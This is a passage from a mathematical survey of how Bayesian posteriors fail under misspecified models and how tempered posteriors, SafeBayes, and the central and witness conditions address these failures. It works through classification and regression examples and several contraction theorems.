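The same example shows that a natural remedy, making the model convex by adding all the mixtures, can increase the classification error. The best mixture has noise rates of zero and a log-loss of 0.549. It gives most of its probability to the wrong label whenever two classifiers are wrong, so predicting its more probable label has an error rate of $1/2$, compared with $1/3$ for any single classifier.

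A good mixture can keep its bad members in the posterior. Let $A$ be a set of members that excludes $\theta^*$, suppose $\theta^*$ has positive prior probability, and let $q_{i-1}$ be the predictive mixture of the posterior restricted to $A$. The recursion that Lian used to prove convergence gives

$$\frac{\pi(A\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)}{\pi(\theta^*\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)}=\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(\theta^*)}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{q_{i-1}(X_i)}{p_{\theta^*}(X_i)}.$$

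The set $A$ gains posterior weight relative to $\theta^*$ as long as its mixture has the lower log-loss, however bad its individual members are. With three classifiers and fixed noise rates this cannot last, because the weights drift until one classifier dominates, and a single member cannot beat $\theta^*$ on average. The infinite construction avoids this because there are always new members. Its mixture has an average log-loss of about 0.6 bits per observation (one bit for each hard case and almost nothing for an easy one), compared with 0.722 bits for $c_0$.

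### Regression with half the points at zero

Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that their example, which uses infinitely many coin-tossing classifiers, is unlikely to arise in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore looked for the same behaviour in ordinary linear regression. Their models are nested. Model $p$ predicts $Y$ from an intercept and the first $p$ covariates, with normal noise of constant but unknown variance $\sigma^2$, and $p$ runs from 0 to a maximum of 50 or 100. The coefficients have normal priors and the variance has an inverse gamma prior, both standard choices. The prior on $p$ is proportional to $1/\{(p+2)(\log(p+2))^2\}$, and a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results.

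They generated each observation by tossing a fair coin. On one side of the coin, all the covariates and $Y$ are exactly zero. On the other, the covariates are independent $N(0,1)$ variables and

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\varepsilon,\qquad\varepsilon\sim N(0,1/20).$$

The KL minimiser has $p=4$, the correct coefficients and $\sigma^2=1/40$, which is the noise variance averaged over both kinds of point. The model contains the true regression function, and only its assumption of constant noise variance is wrong. Every member of the model has infinite KL divergence from $P$, because $Y$ has no spread at the easy points, but the excess KL risk is still well defined. In a comparison experiment the model is correct, because no points are at zero and all the noise has variance $1/40$. The results are averages over 30 runs.

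With the correct model, the ordinary posterior did very well, and raising the maximum $p$ from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. With the wrong model, it selected far too many covariates. Grünwald and van Ommen report in their 2014 preprint that its squared-error risk, averaged over the first 100 observations, was about three times that of the best member (roughly 0.075 against 0.025). Least squares on the four relevant covariates would have a risk of about 0.027 at $n=100$. In a version with polynomials of a single input, where the best model has $p=0$, the most probable model after 50 observations had $p$ near 50. The posterior also predicted smaller errors than it made.

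Tempered posteriors avoided most of this. Grünwald and van Ommen chose the learning rate with their SafeBayes algorithm, which picks the $\eta$ whose posterior draws would have had the lowest total log-loss on successive observations. It consistently chose values below 1, such as about 0.4 in the polynomial version at $n=100$. The tempered posterior needed about twice as many observations as in the correct-model experiment to reach a given squared-error risk, as expected when half the points carry almost no information.

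A rough calculation with the Bayesian information criterion, which has a penalty of $\frac12\log n$ per coefficient, suggests why points that lie exactly on the true regression line do harm. Fitting $k$ irrelevant coefficients to $m$ noisy points leaves a fraction $1-k/m$ of the noise in the residuals. The estimated variance shrinks by the same factor, which raises the density at all $n$ points, including those on the line. The log-likelihood therefore rises by $\frac n2\log\{1/(1-k/m)\}$.

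| Observations | Noisy points | Irrelevant coefficients | Noise left | Gain (nats) | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 55% | 30 | 104 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 10% | 115 | 104 |
| 200 | 100 | 45 | 55% | 60 | 119 |
| 200 | 100 | 95 | 5% | 300 | 252 |

With 100 observations, 45 useless coefficients improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for including them if half the points are easy, but not if every point is noisy. With 200 observations, half of them easy, 45 useless coefficients no longer improve the fit enough, but 95 do, if the model allows that many. Grünwald and van Ommen found that AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems with these data.

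### A mixture that imitates varying noise

Every member of the regression model has the same noise variance at all $x$, but mixing members with different slopes makes the predictive variance depend on $x$. If the slopes have posterior covariance matrix $\sigma^2\Sigma$, the predictive variance at $x$ is $\sigma^2(1+x^\top\Sigma x)$. This is close to $\sigma^2$ at the easy points, where the covariates are zero, and larger elsewhere. A posterior with a very small $\sigma^2$ and widely scattered slopes can therefore approximate noise whose variance changes with $x$.

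Suppose there are many covariates, $\sigma^2=1/400$, and the slopes are scattered around the true ones so that predictions at a noisy point have variance 0.0475. The mixture then has variance 0.05 at the noisy points, which matches the true variance, and 0.0025 at the easy ones. Its predictive risk is about $-0.65$ nats. A single draw from the posterior has far too small a noise variance, and the posterior-averaged risk is about 8.1 nats.

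The posterior in the experiment gained in the same way, although its average slopes were also wrong. Its predictive variance at the easy points was far below $1/40$, which more than made up for poor predictions elsewhere. In one run that Grünwald and van Ommen plotted, the mixture's total log-loss stayed below that of the best member until about $n=100$, and was more than 30 nats lower near $n=90$. By Markov's inequality, if the data came from a member drawn from the prior, the mixture would beat that member by $K$ nats or more with probability at most $e^{-K}$, so a lead this large is strong evidence against the model or the prior. Single draws from the posterior had a very high log-loss over the same period, but did almost as well as the mixture after about 100 observations.

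The mixture achieved the low log-loss that Bayes' rule is meant to produce, and Grünwald and van Ommen accept that the standard posterior is fine for anyone interested only in log-loss. For a single member of the model, low log-loss also implies low squared error and a reliable estimate of that error, but a mixture of members offers no such guarantee. People usually fit a regression to learn its coefficients or to predict $Y$ with small squared error, and the mixture did poorly at both despite its low log-loss.

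### Lasting failure and slow recovery

The failure is provably permanent in the classification example. In the regression experiments with a maximum $p$ of 50 or 100, the ordinary posterior eventually recovered, though much later for 100 than for 50. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports that, in general, when the list of submodels is finite, the posterior eventually favours the best one but may favour arbitrarily bad ones at fairly large sample sizes.

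Grünwald and van Ommen also tested Bayesian ridge regression, a single model that includes all 50 covariates and has a normal prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero. The ordinary posterior again had a high squared-error risk up to a certain sample size and then recovered very slowly. Recovery took much longer with 100 covariates. The common practice of estimating the strength of the pull by maximising the marginal likelihood (empirical Bayes) did not help, because this minimises the total log-loss of the predictive mixtures and so favours hypercompression. When the model was correct, tempering unexpectedly beat the ordinary ridge posterior, apparently because the true coefficients were much smaller than is typical under the prior.

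The "inconsistency" in the regression paper's title is a conjecture. The paper states that there is no proof, but that permanent failure is expected if $p$ has no upper limit. The evidence is that recovery takes more data as the maximum $p$ grows, and that the model violates the conditions of De Blasi and Walker's consistency theorem. The trend suggests permanent failure, but no experiment with a finite maximum can settle what happens without one.

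The failure also depends on the design. When the easy points had a little variance, the effect was smaller but persisted. Fixing $\sigma^2$ well above $1/40$ prevented it. This fits the explanation, because the predictive variance then cannot fall below $\sigma^2$. One standard prior from the model-averaging literature also worked well until the share of easy points increased.

The most direct fix is to let the noise variance depend on $x$, which would remove the mismatch that the mixture benefits from. Grünwald and Langford considered the equivalent fix for classification, a prior over all classifiers and all ways the noise might vary. They agreed that it restores consistency but warned that such a large model may need far more data, and that analysts seldom know how the noise behaves. Modelling the variance seems the better first step for a regression with visible clusters of nearly noiseless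 points, while tempering is more useful when nobody knows which assumption has failed.

### Later replications

In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian learning*, De Heide (2021) tested whether the failure depends on the prior or on linear regression. The Bayesian lasso uses a prior that favours coefficients near zero more sharply than the normal prior does, and it had worked on Grünwald and van Ommen's original data. De Heide replaced their covariates with sines and cosines of a single input, again moved about half the points to $(0,0)$, and set the true regression function to zero. The Bayesian lasso then fitted the noise, as did the horseshoe, another prior designed for models with few relevant covariates. The lasso's predictive variance was small near the data and large between them, as expected under hypercompression. At $\eta=0.25$ the variance was almost constant and the fit was good.

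The thesis also reports that ordinary Bayesian logistic regression failed in a simulation, and that tempered posteriors predicted substantially better than the standard Bayesian lasso and horseshoe on two real data sets. The real data matter most here because they were not constructed with half the points at zero, but two data sets are too few to say how often such failures occur in practice. De Heide also proves that generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, satisfy the central condition if the outcomes have exponentially light tails. That is, there is some positive $\eta$ for which $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\eta L_\theta}]\le1$ for every member of the model.

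## 2016–2020: Bounds for posteriors with a tempered likelihood

Lowering the learning rate helped in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, where the model was wrong. The earliest theorems about tempered posteriors, however, assumed a correct model and showed that the prior-mass condition alone is enough when $\eta$ is below 1.

### Results for correct models before 2016

Walker and Hjort (2001), in *On Bayesian consistency*, studied the case $\eta=1/2$. They treated the tempered posterior as an ordinary posterior with a data-dependent prior, which is the original prior divided by the square root of the likelihood. The tempered posterior is Hellinger consistent whenever the original prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth. Xing and Ranneby (2012), in *On strong Hellinger consistency of posterior distributions*, extended this result to every $\eta$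 between 0 and 1.

Tests become unnecessary when $\eta$ is below 1 because, in a correct model, each member far from the truth then has an exponentially small average weight in the numerator of the posterior. The same is true of any collection of such members, however large, because their prior probabilities add up to at most 1. At $\eta=1$ the average weight need not shrink, which is why Schwartz needed tests.

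Zhang's inequality turns this into a rate. Suppose the members within $\varepsilon^2$ of the truth in KL divergence have prior probability at least $e^{-Cn\varepsilon^2}$. Kruijer and van der Vaart (2013), in *Analyzing posteriors by the information inequality*, give a bound that for independent observations becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}h^2(P,P_\theta)\big]\le\frac{\eta+C}{\min(\eta,1-\eta)}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

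With $C=1$, the factor is 3 at $\eta=1/2$, 19 at $\eta=0.9$ and 199 at $\eta=0.99$. The method does not cover $\eta=1$ because that would require the mean of the likelihood ratio raised to a power above 1, which can be infinite. For the ordinary posterior, Kruijer and van der Vaart add a condition on the richness of the model. They describe tempered posteriors as more stable, meaning that the method works in more situations, not that it works better where the ordinary posterior also works.

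### A contraction theorem without tests

Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2019), in *Bayesian Fractional Posteriors*, proved a theorem that covers correct and wrong models together, and also dependent data. For independent observations, they measure the distance of a member from the KL minimiser by

$$\Delta_\eta(\theta)=-\frac1{1-\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\theta^*}}\Big)^\eta\Big]=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,A_\eta(\theta),$$

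a rescaled version of Zhang's annealed risk. In a correct model it is the Rényi divergence $D_\eta(P_\theta,P)$. Suppose that $n\varepsilon_n^2\ge2$ and

$$\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta]\le\varepsilon_n^2,\ \mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]\le\varepsilon_n^2\big)\ge e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-2/(n\varepsilon_n^2)$,

$$\pi_\eta\Big(\Delta_\eta(\theta)\ge\frac{5\varepsilon_n^2}{1-\eta}\ \Big|\ X_1,\dots,X_n\Big)\le e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}.$$

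The proof takes only a few lines. Let $U$ be the set of members with $(1-\eta)\Delta_\eta(\theta)\ge5\varepsilon_n^2$, and divide every likelihood by that of $\theta^*$.

1. For a fixed $\theta$ in $U$, the tempered likelihood ratio has mean $e^{-n(1-\eta)\Delta_\eta(\theta)}\le e^{-5n\varepsilon_n^2}$, by the definition of $\Delta_\eta$ and independence.
2. Averaging over the prior and exchanging the two averages gives the same bound for the mean of the numerator. By Markov's inequality, the numerator exceeds $e^{-4n\varepsilon_n^2}$ with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$.
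3. The argument with Chebyshev's inequality that Ghosal and colleagues used for correct models shows that the denominator is at least $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}e^{-2\eta n\varepsilon_n^2}\ge e^{-3n\varepsilon_n^2}$, except with probability $1/(n\varepsilon_n^2)$.
4. The ratio is therefore at most $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$.

The full theorem lets the threshold vary, and the posterior probability that $\Delta_\eta$ exceeds it falls exponentially as the threshold grows. Bhattacharya and colleagues can therefore also bound the posterior average of $\Delta_\eta$, which is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_n^2/(1-\eta)$ when $\Delta_\eta$ is non-negative. The same bound holds for squared Hellinger distance when the model is correct and $\eta\ge1/2$.

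### The factor 1/(1−η)

The factor $1/(1-\eta)$ is part of the bound and need not appear in the tempered posterior's actual risk, although Bhattacharya and colleagues describe it as a disadvantage of tempering when the ordinary posterior also converges. In the model $N(\theta,1)$ with a flat prior and true variance 1, the expected posterior-averaged KL risk is $(1+1/\eta)/(2n)$. At $\eta=0.99$ this is half a per cent above its value at $\eta=1$, whereas the factor $1/(1-\eta)$ is 100. Another theorem in their paper shows that, for a fixed sample, the tempered posterior converges to the ordinary one as $\eta$ approaches 1. So if the ordinary posterior behaves well, a tempered posterior with $\eta$ close enough to 1 does too.

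Raising $\eta$ does not lead to a bound on KL risk either. As $\eta$ approaches 1, $D_\eta(P_\theta,P)$ approaches $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta,P)$, which has its arguments in the wrong order. The annealed risk approaches the KL risk $\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)$ as $\eta$ approaches zero, but the bound then has a factor of $1/\eta$, which grows without limit. At any fixed $\eta$, bounding the KL risk still requires a further condition, such as bounded likelihood ratios.

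### Barron's counterexample at a lower learning rate

In Barron's counterexample, the ordinary posterior moves to step densities that fit the sample by chance. Tempering with $\eta<1$ prevents this. A fraction of about $2^{-n}$ of the step densities on a fine partition fit all the observations, and each now has weight $2^{\eta n}$ instead of $2^n$, so together they contribute about $2^{-(1-\eta)n}$. The smooth densities contribute roughly $e^{-2\sqrt{\eta n}}$. With 100 observations and $\eta=1/2$, the step densities contribute about $e^{-35}$ and the smooth densities about $e^{-14}$.

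Bhattacharya and colleagues state that the tempered posterior converges at the rate $n^{-1/3}$ in this example, because the prior gives mass of at least $e^{-C/\varepsilon}$ to the neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$. This appears to be a slip. The smooth density $f_\theta$ has KL divergence $\theta$ from the truth, so the mass is only about $e^{-1/\varepsilon^2}$ and the rate is $n^{-1/4}$.

A direct calculation confirms the slower rate. Among the smooth densities, the tempered posterior weight is largest where $1/\theta+\eta n\theta$ is smallest, apart from random terms negligible in large samples. The posterior therefore concentrates near $\theta=1/\sqrt{\eta n}$. The squared Hellinger distance of $f_\theta$ from the truth is about $\theta/2$, so the distance is about $(4\eta n)^{-1/4}$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=1/2$, this distance is 0.084, while $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.046.

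In this example, the posterior-averaged KL risk stays infinite even with tempering, because the step densities keep a tiny but positive posterior probability. Zhang says he uses divergences that are always finite because the KL risk can be infinite in this way.

### Priors with heavy tails

When the model is correct, the practical benefit of tempering is a wider choice of priors. The contraction theorem for tempered posteriors does not need the remaining-mass condition of Ghosal and colleagues. That condition requires exponentially small prior probability outside a well-behaved part of the model, which usually excludes heavy-tailed priors.

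One example is regression with a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A parameter $a$ controls how quickly the functions vary. For a true function of smoothness $\beta$ with $d$ inputs, Bhattacharya and colleagues show that the tempered posterior achieves the rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithms, with a prior that does not depend on $\beta$. Their proof requires only a lower bound on the prior density of $a$, while the corresponding theorem for the ordinary posterior also requires an upper bound of the same order. This is a difference in what has been proved, and nobody has shown that the ordinary posterior fails with the heavier-tailed priors that the upper bound excludes.

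Later work supports the view that tempering is often used to make proofs easier. Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2024), in *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes*, study compositions of several Gaussian processes, with a heavy-tailed prior on the parameters that control how quickly each one varies. They mostly use tempered posteriors "for technical convenience", and they obtain results for the ordinary posterior by adding a suitable prior on the noise variance. In normal regression with known variance $\sigma^2$, tempering with learning rate $\eta$ gives exactly the ordinary posterior of a model with variance $\sigma^2/\eta$.

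### Variational approximations

Computing a posterior exactly is often too expensive, and a common substitute is a variational approximation. This is the member $\tilde\pi_\eta$ of a tractable family $\mathcal F$, such as the normal distributions, that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi_\eta)$ over $\rho$ in $\mathcal F$. Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, noticed that a PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every $\rho$ at once, and hence for $\tilde\pi_\eta$. The approximation also minimises the right-hand side of the inequality within $\mathcal F$. For a correct model this gives

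$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\tilde\pi_\eta}D_\eta(P_\theta,P)\big]\le\min_{\rho\in\mathcal F}\Big\{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)}{n(1-\eta)}\Big\}.$$

If some $\rho_n$ in $\mathcal F$ has average KL risk at most $\varepsilon_n^2$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_n,\pi)\le n\varepsilon_n^2$, the right-hand side is at most $(1+\eta)\varepsilon_n^2/(1-\eta)$. When $\mathcal F$ contains all distributions, the prior restricted to a KL neighbourhood can serve as $\rho_n$, and the requirement reduces to the usual prior-mass condition. A smaller family, such as the normal distributions, seldom contains this restricted prior, so one has to find another $\rho_n$.

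Suppose a model has ten parameters, its KL divergence is half the squared distance between parameters, and the prior is standard normal. Let the true parameter have squared length 10, and let $\rho_n$ be normal, centred at the true parameter, with variance $1/n$ in each coordinate. For $n=10{,}000$, $\rho_n$ has an average KL risk of 0.0005 and a divergence from the prior of about 46, which gives a bound of about 0.01 at $\eta=1/2$. The coordinates of $\rho_n$ are independent, so a family without correlations is rich enough. A family whose variances could not fall below 0.01 would be too small, because the average KL risk would stay at 0.05 or more however large the sample.

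Alquier and Ridgway apply the method to logistic regression, density estimation and matrix completion. In matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a large table, an approximation that treats blocks of parameters as independent still converges at the best possible rate. Their theorem requires $\eta<1$, so it does not cover the approximations to the ordinary posterior that most practitioners compute.

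### Alquier and Ridgway's bound for wrong models

The inequality also holds when no member equals $P$. If some $\rho_n$ in $\mathcal F$ has average excess KL risk at most $\varepsilon_n^2$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_n,\pi)\le n\varepsilon_n^2$, Alquier and Ridgway obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\tilde\pi_\eta}D_\eta(P_\theta,P)\big]\le\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\min_\theta\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)+\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\,\varepsilon_n^2.$$

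The left-hand side is a Rényi divergence and the first term on the right is a multiple of a KL divergence. So even when $\varepsilon_n$ has fallen to zero, members of the model much worse than the KL minimiser can satisfy the inequality.

Dividing both sides by $\eta/(1-\eta)$ makes the multiplier 1, but the left-hand side becomes $D_{1-\eta}(P,P_\theta)$, which is still smaller than $\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)$, and the gap does not shrink as $n$ grows. For the model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(0,4)$, the smallest KL divergence is 0.807. At $\eta=1/2$ the Rényi divergence is $0.223+0.1\,\theta^2$, so even with unlimited data the bound allows an average $\theta^2$ of 5.8, which is an excess KL risk of 2.9 nats. A smaller $\eta$ narrows the gap but increases the rate term.

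| Learning rate | Factor on $\varepsilon_n^2$ after dividing | Excess KL risk still permitted with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 1/8 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 1/100 | 101 | 0.023 |

The tempered posterior itself does far better. At $\eta=1/2$ and with a flat prior, its expected excess KL risk is $3/n$.

The bound becomes useful when the model is nearly right. If the true variance is 1.1 instead of 4, the smallest KL divergence is 0.0023, and at $\eta=1/2$ the bound on the excess KL risk tends to only 0.0025. Alquier and Ridgway note that the bound is informative when the smallest divergence is small. It works well for models that grow with the sample and whose smallest divergence shrinks as they grow, and in their density estimation example it gives the best possible rate.

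### A divergence that can be negative

The contraction theorem of Bhattacharya and colleagues avoids this gap by comparing $\theta$ with $\theta^*$ instead of with the truth. Its weak point is the quantity $\Delta_\eta$. For the model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(0,s^2)$, the KL minimiser is $\theta^*=0$, and rescaling the annealed risk calculated earlier gives

$$\Delta_\eta(\theta)=\frac{\eta(1-\eta s^2)}{2(1-\eta)}\,\theta^2.$$

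If $\eta>1/s^2$, the divergence $\Delta_\eta(\theta)$ is negative for every $\theta\ne0$. For example, with $s^2=4$ and $\eta=1/2$, $\Delta_\eta(\theta)=-\theta^2/2$, which is minus the excess KL risk. The theorem limits the posterior probability of members with a large positive $\Delta_\eta$, and here there are none, so it gives no information. The posterior nevertheless converges to $\theta^*$ at the usual rate. At $\eta=1/8$ the divergence is positive, and the theorem shows that most of the posterior probability is on $\theta^2<160\,\varepsilon_n^2$.

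Bhattacharya and colleagues claim in a lemma that $\Delta_\eta$ is non-negative for every $\eta$ between 0 and 1 if either the set of densities is convex or $\theta^*$ is an interior point of the parameter space. The lemma first appeared in the 2016 preprint of Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang's *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, and the published version keeps the same wording. The normal example shows that the second condition is not sufficient, because $\theta^* = 0$ is an interior point of the real line.

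Like the earlier argument for convex models, the proof moves from $p_{\theta^*}$ towards $p_\theta$ along mixtures of the two, and it needs the mixtures close to $p_{\theta^*}$ to belong to the model. An interior $\theta^*$ does not guarantee this, as the normal model shows. The interior-point condition is sufficient when the parameters are mixture weights, as in one of the paper's examples. The published paper states elsewhere that the divergence "is not guaranteed to be positive in general", and it verifies convexity separately in both of its applications to wrong models, so the error does not affect them. But a reader who relied on the interior-point condition for an ordinary parametric model could draw a false conclusion.

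### Convex regression with the right noise

One of these applications gives a bound on excess KL risk itself. The data are $Y_i=\mu_0(x_i)+e_i$ with fixed inputs $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions and $N(0,1)$ errors. The model contains only convex functions with bounded slopes, while $\mu_0$ may be any continuous function. Write $\|\cdot\|$ and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for the root mean square and the average product over the inputs, and let $\mu^*$ be the convex function nearest to $\mu_0$. Then, per observation,

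$$R(\mu)=\tfrac12\|\mu-\mu^*\|^2+\langle\mu-\mu^*,\mu^*-\mu_0\rangle,$$

$$A_\eta(\mu)=\tfrac12(1-\eta)\|\mu-\mu^*\|^2+\langle\mu-\mu^*,\mu^*-\mu_0\rangle.$$

The inner product is non-negative because $\mu^*$ is the nearest point of a convex set. The annealed risk is therefore at least $1-\eta$ times the excess KL risk, and a bound on one gives a bound on the other. With a prior on maxima of a random number of planes, and provided that such maxima approximate $\mu^*$ well, Bhattacharya and colleagues obtain

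$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\pi_\eta}\|\mu-\mu_0\|^2\le\min_\mu\|\mu-\mu_0\|^2+\frac{C}{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\varepsilon_n^2$$

with probability tending to 1, where $\varepsilon_n^2$ is $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ up to logarithms. The smallest error now has multiplier 1. The proof also avoids counting how many convex functions it takes to cover the class, which is a hard problem in several dimensions.

This result depends on the model having the right noise variance. If the errors had variance $s^2$, the coefficient $1-\eta$ in the annealed risk would become $1-\eta s^2$, and the argument would hold only for $\eta<1/s^2$, as in the one-parameter example. A statistician who does not know $s^2$ cannot tell whether a given learning rate is low enough. If the errors are as heavy-tailed as Student's t with two degrees of freedom, no positive learning rate is low enough.

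## 2020: Two tail conditions that replace bounded likelihood ratios

Zhang's inequality bounds the annealed risk of a posterior, which can be far below its excess KL risk. If likelihood ratios are bounded, the inequality also gives a bound on KL risk for correct models. But this assumption excludes most models of unbounded data, and wrong models need a Bernstein condition as well. In the final version of their paper, published in 2020, Grünwald and Mehta replace both assumptions with conditions on the two tails of the excess loss. The central condition limits how often a bad member of the model has a much lower loss than the KL minimiser, while the witness condition limits how much of a member's risk can come from rare, very large losses.

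### The central condition

A model satisfies the central condition with constant $\bar\eta>0$ if, for every member,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\bar\eta L_\theta}\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\theta^*}}\Big)^{\bar\eta}\Big]\le1.$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the log-likelihood of $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by at least $a$ nats at one observation is then at most $e^{-\bar\eta a}$. For $a=5$, this bound is 0.7% at $\bar\eta=1$ and 29% at $\bar\eta=1/4$. By Jensen's inequality, a model that satisfies the condition at $\bar\eta$ also satisfies it at every smaller value, so the annealed risk $A_\eta(\theta)$ is non-negative for all $\eta\le\bar\eta$.

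The central condition had appeared without a name in earlier proofs, usually with $\bar\eta=1$. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) named it in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* and showed that, for bounded losses, it is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with exponent 1, up to constants. They left open whether it gives fast rates for unbounded losses in general. The two conditions differ for unbounded losses because the Bernstein condition restricts both tails of $L_\theta$, while the central condition restricts only the lower one. For example, if the model $N(\theta,1)$ is correct and $\theta$ is unrestricted, the central condition holds with $\bar\eta=1$, but the second moment of the excess loss is $2R(\theta)+R(\theta)^2$, which no constant multiple of $R(\theta)$ can bound.

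Every correct or convex model satisfies the central condition with $\bar\eta=1$, because the mean of $p_\theta/p_{\theta^*}$ under $P$ is then at most 1. For other wrong models, $\bar\eta$ depends on $P$ and can be above or below 1. In the model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(\mu,s^2)$, the annealed risk is $(1-\eta s^2)R(\theta)$, so the largest $\bar\eta$ that satisfies the condition is $1/s^2$, for example $1/4$ when $s^2=4$. If the model's variance is $\sigma^2$ instead of 1, the limit is $\sigma^2/s^2$.

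Grünwald and Mehta prove that this ratio is also an upper limit on $\bar\eta$ in other one-parameter exponential families, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance under the KL minimiser. A positive $\bar\eta$ exists if the parameters lie in a closed interval inside their natural range and the data have exponentially light tails.

For the coin with heads probability 0.51 and the model $\{1/4,3/4\}$, the condition is

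$$0.51\cdot3^{-\eta}+0.49\cdot3^{\eta}\le1.$$

Multiplying by $3^\eta$ gives a quadratic in $3^\eta$ with roots 1 and $0.51/0.49$, so

$$\bar\eta=\frac{\log(0.51/0.49)}{\log3}\approx0.036.$$

This is four times the learning rate of $1/(2B)\approx0.009$ that the Bernstein argument allowed.

The condition also explains how tempering repairs the endless list of classifiers. Each bad classifier is right where the best is wrong on 10% of observations, and wrong where the best is right on 20%. With the best classifier's noise rate of 0.2 for both, the likelihood ratio is 4 in the former case, $1/4$ in the latter and 1 otherwise, so the condition is

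$$0.7+0.1\cdot4^{\eta}+0.2\cdot4^{-\eta}\le1,$$

which holds up to $\eta=1/2$. At $\eta=1/2$ the other noise rates give smaller values of the expectation, so $\bar\eta=1/2$ for the whole model. The ordinary posterior, which fails permanently in this example, uses twice that rate.

Grünwald and Mehta also cite the regression failures as evidence that staying below $\bar\eta$ matters in practice. With the noise variance fixed at $1/40$ in that example, $\bar\eta$ is again $1/2$. If the variance is free, as it was in the experiments, no positive $\bar\eta$ works, because the density at the points exactly at zero grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. A theorem for that case needs a lower limit on the variance.

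### A distance suited to wrong models

The central condition alone yields a convergence theorem, though not one about KL risk. For each member, reweight the true density by the likelihood ratio:

$$q_\theta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{-\bar\eta L_\theta(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\bar\eta L_\theta}]},\qquad d^2(\theta^*,\theta)=\frac1{\bar\eta}\,h^2(P,Q_\theta).$$

Grünwald and Mehta call $d$ the misspecification metric. At $\bar\eta=1$, $Q_\theta$ is the measure that Kleijn and van der Vaart used in their tests, rescaled to total mass 1. When the model is correct, $Q_\theta=P_\theta$ and $d$ is the ordinary Hellinger distance. In the model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(\mu,s^2)$, $Q_\theta$ is $N(\theta,s^2)$, so the metric compares normal distributions with the true variance $s^2$ rather than the model's variance of 1.

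For every $\eta<\bar\eta$, in expectation over samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}\big[d^2(\theta^*,\theta)\big]\le\max\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{\bar\eta-\eta}\Big\}\,\mathrm{IC}_\eta(\pi_\eta).$$

The proof uses the Rényi divergence of order $1-\eta/\bar\eta$ between $P$ and $Q_\theta$, which equals $\bar\eta A_\eta(\theta)+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\bar\eta L_\theta}]$. The central condition makes the last term at most zero. Squared Hellinger distance is at most a constant times this divergence, and Zhang's inequality bounds the annealed risk. The published theorem has the factor $\eta/(\bar\eta-\eta)$ for every $\eta$, which is too small when $\eta$ is well below $\bar\eta/2$. As $\eta$ approached zero, the theorem would imply that the distance is zero even for an estimator that always returns the same wrong parameter.

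In the classification example, every bad classifier is more than some fixed positive distance from the best one. The best classifier has positive prior probability, so the information complexity tends to zero. The posterior probability of the bad classifiers therefore tends to zero at any $\eta<1/2$, whereas at $\eta=1$ it tends to 1.

### The witness condition

The misspecification metric, like Hellinger distance, can be small when the KL risk is large. To exclude such cases, the witness condition requires constants $u>0$ and $0<c\le1$ such that every member satisfies

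$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[L_\theta\,\mathbf 1\{L_\theta\le u\}\big]\ge c\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta].$$

The witness condition, in full the "empirical witness of badness" condition, requires that at least a share $c$ of each member's excess risk remain after discarding the outcomes where its loss exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by more than $u$. The name reflects the idea that a sample should have a fair chance of showing that a bad member is bad. If the excess loss never exceeds $u$, the condition holds with $c=1$.

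Grünwald and Mehta give an example of what it excludes. The best predictor always has loss 1, while rival $j$, for $j=1,2,\dots$, has loss $2j$ with probability $1/j$ and loss 0 otherwise. Each rival's expected loss is 2, so its excess risk is 1. For $j=10{,}000$, about 99% of samples of 100 observations contain no large loss, and in those samples the rival has a lower loss than the best predictor on every observation.

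The central condition also excludes this list of rivals, since for large $j$ they almost always beat the best predictor by 1. The earlier event, with probability 0.001 under $P$ and $e^{-10{,}000}$ under $Q$, better illustrates why both conditions are necessary. A model containing only $P$ and $Q$ is correct, so it satisfies the central condition with $\bar\eta=1$. But the excess loss of $Q$ is about 9,993 when the event occurs and slightly negative otherwise, so the witness condition fails for any $u$ below about 9,993.

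### From annealed risk to KL risk

Suppose the central condition holds with $\bar\eta$ and the witness condition with $u$ and $c$. Then for every member and every $\eta$ between 0 and $\bar\eta$,

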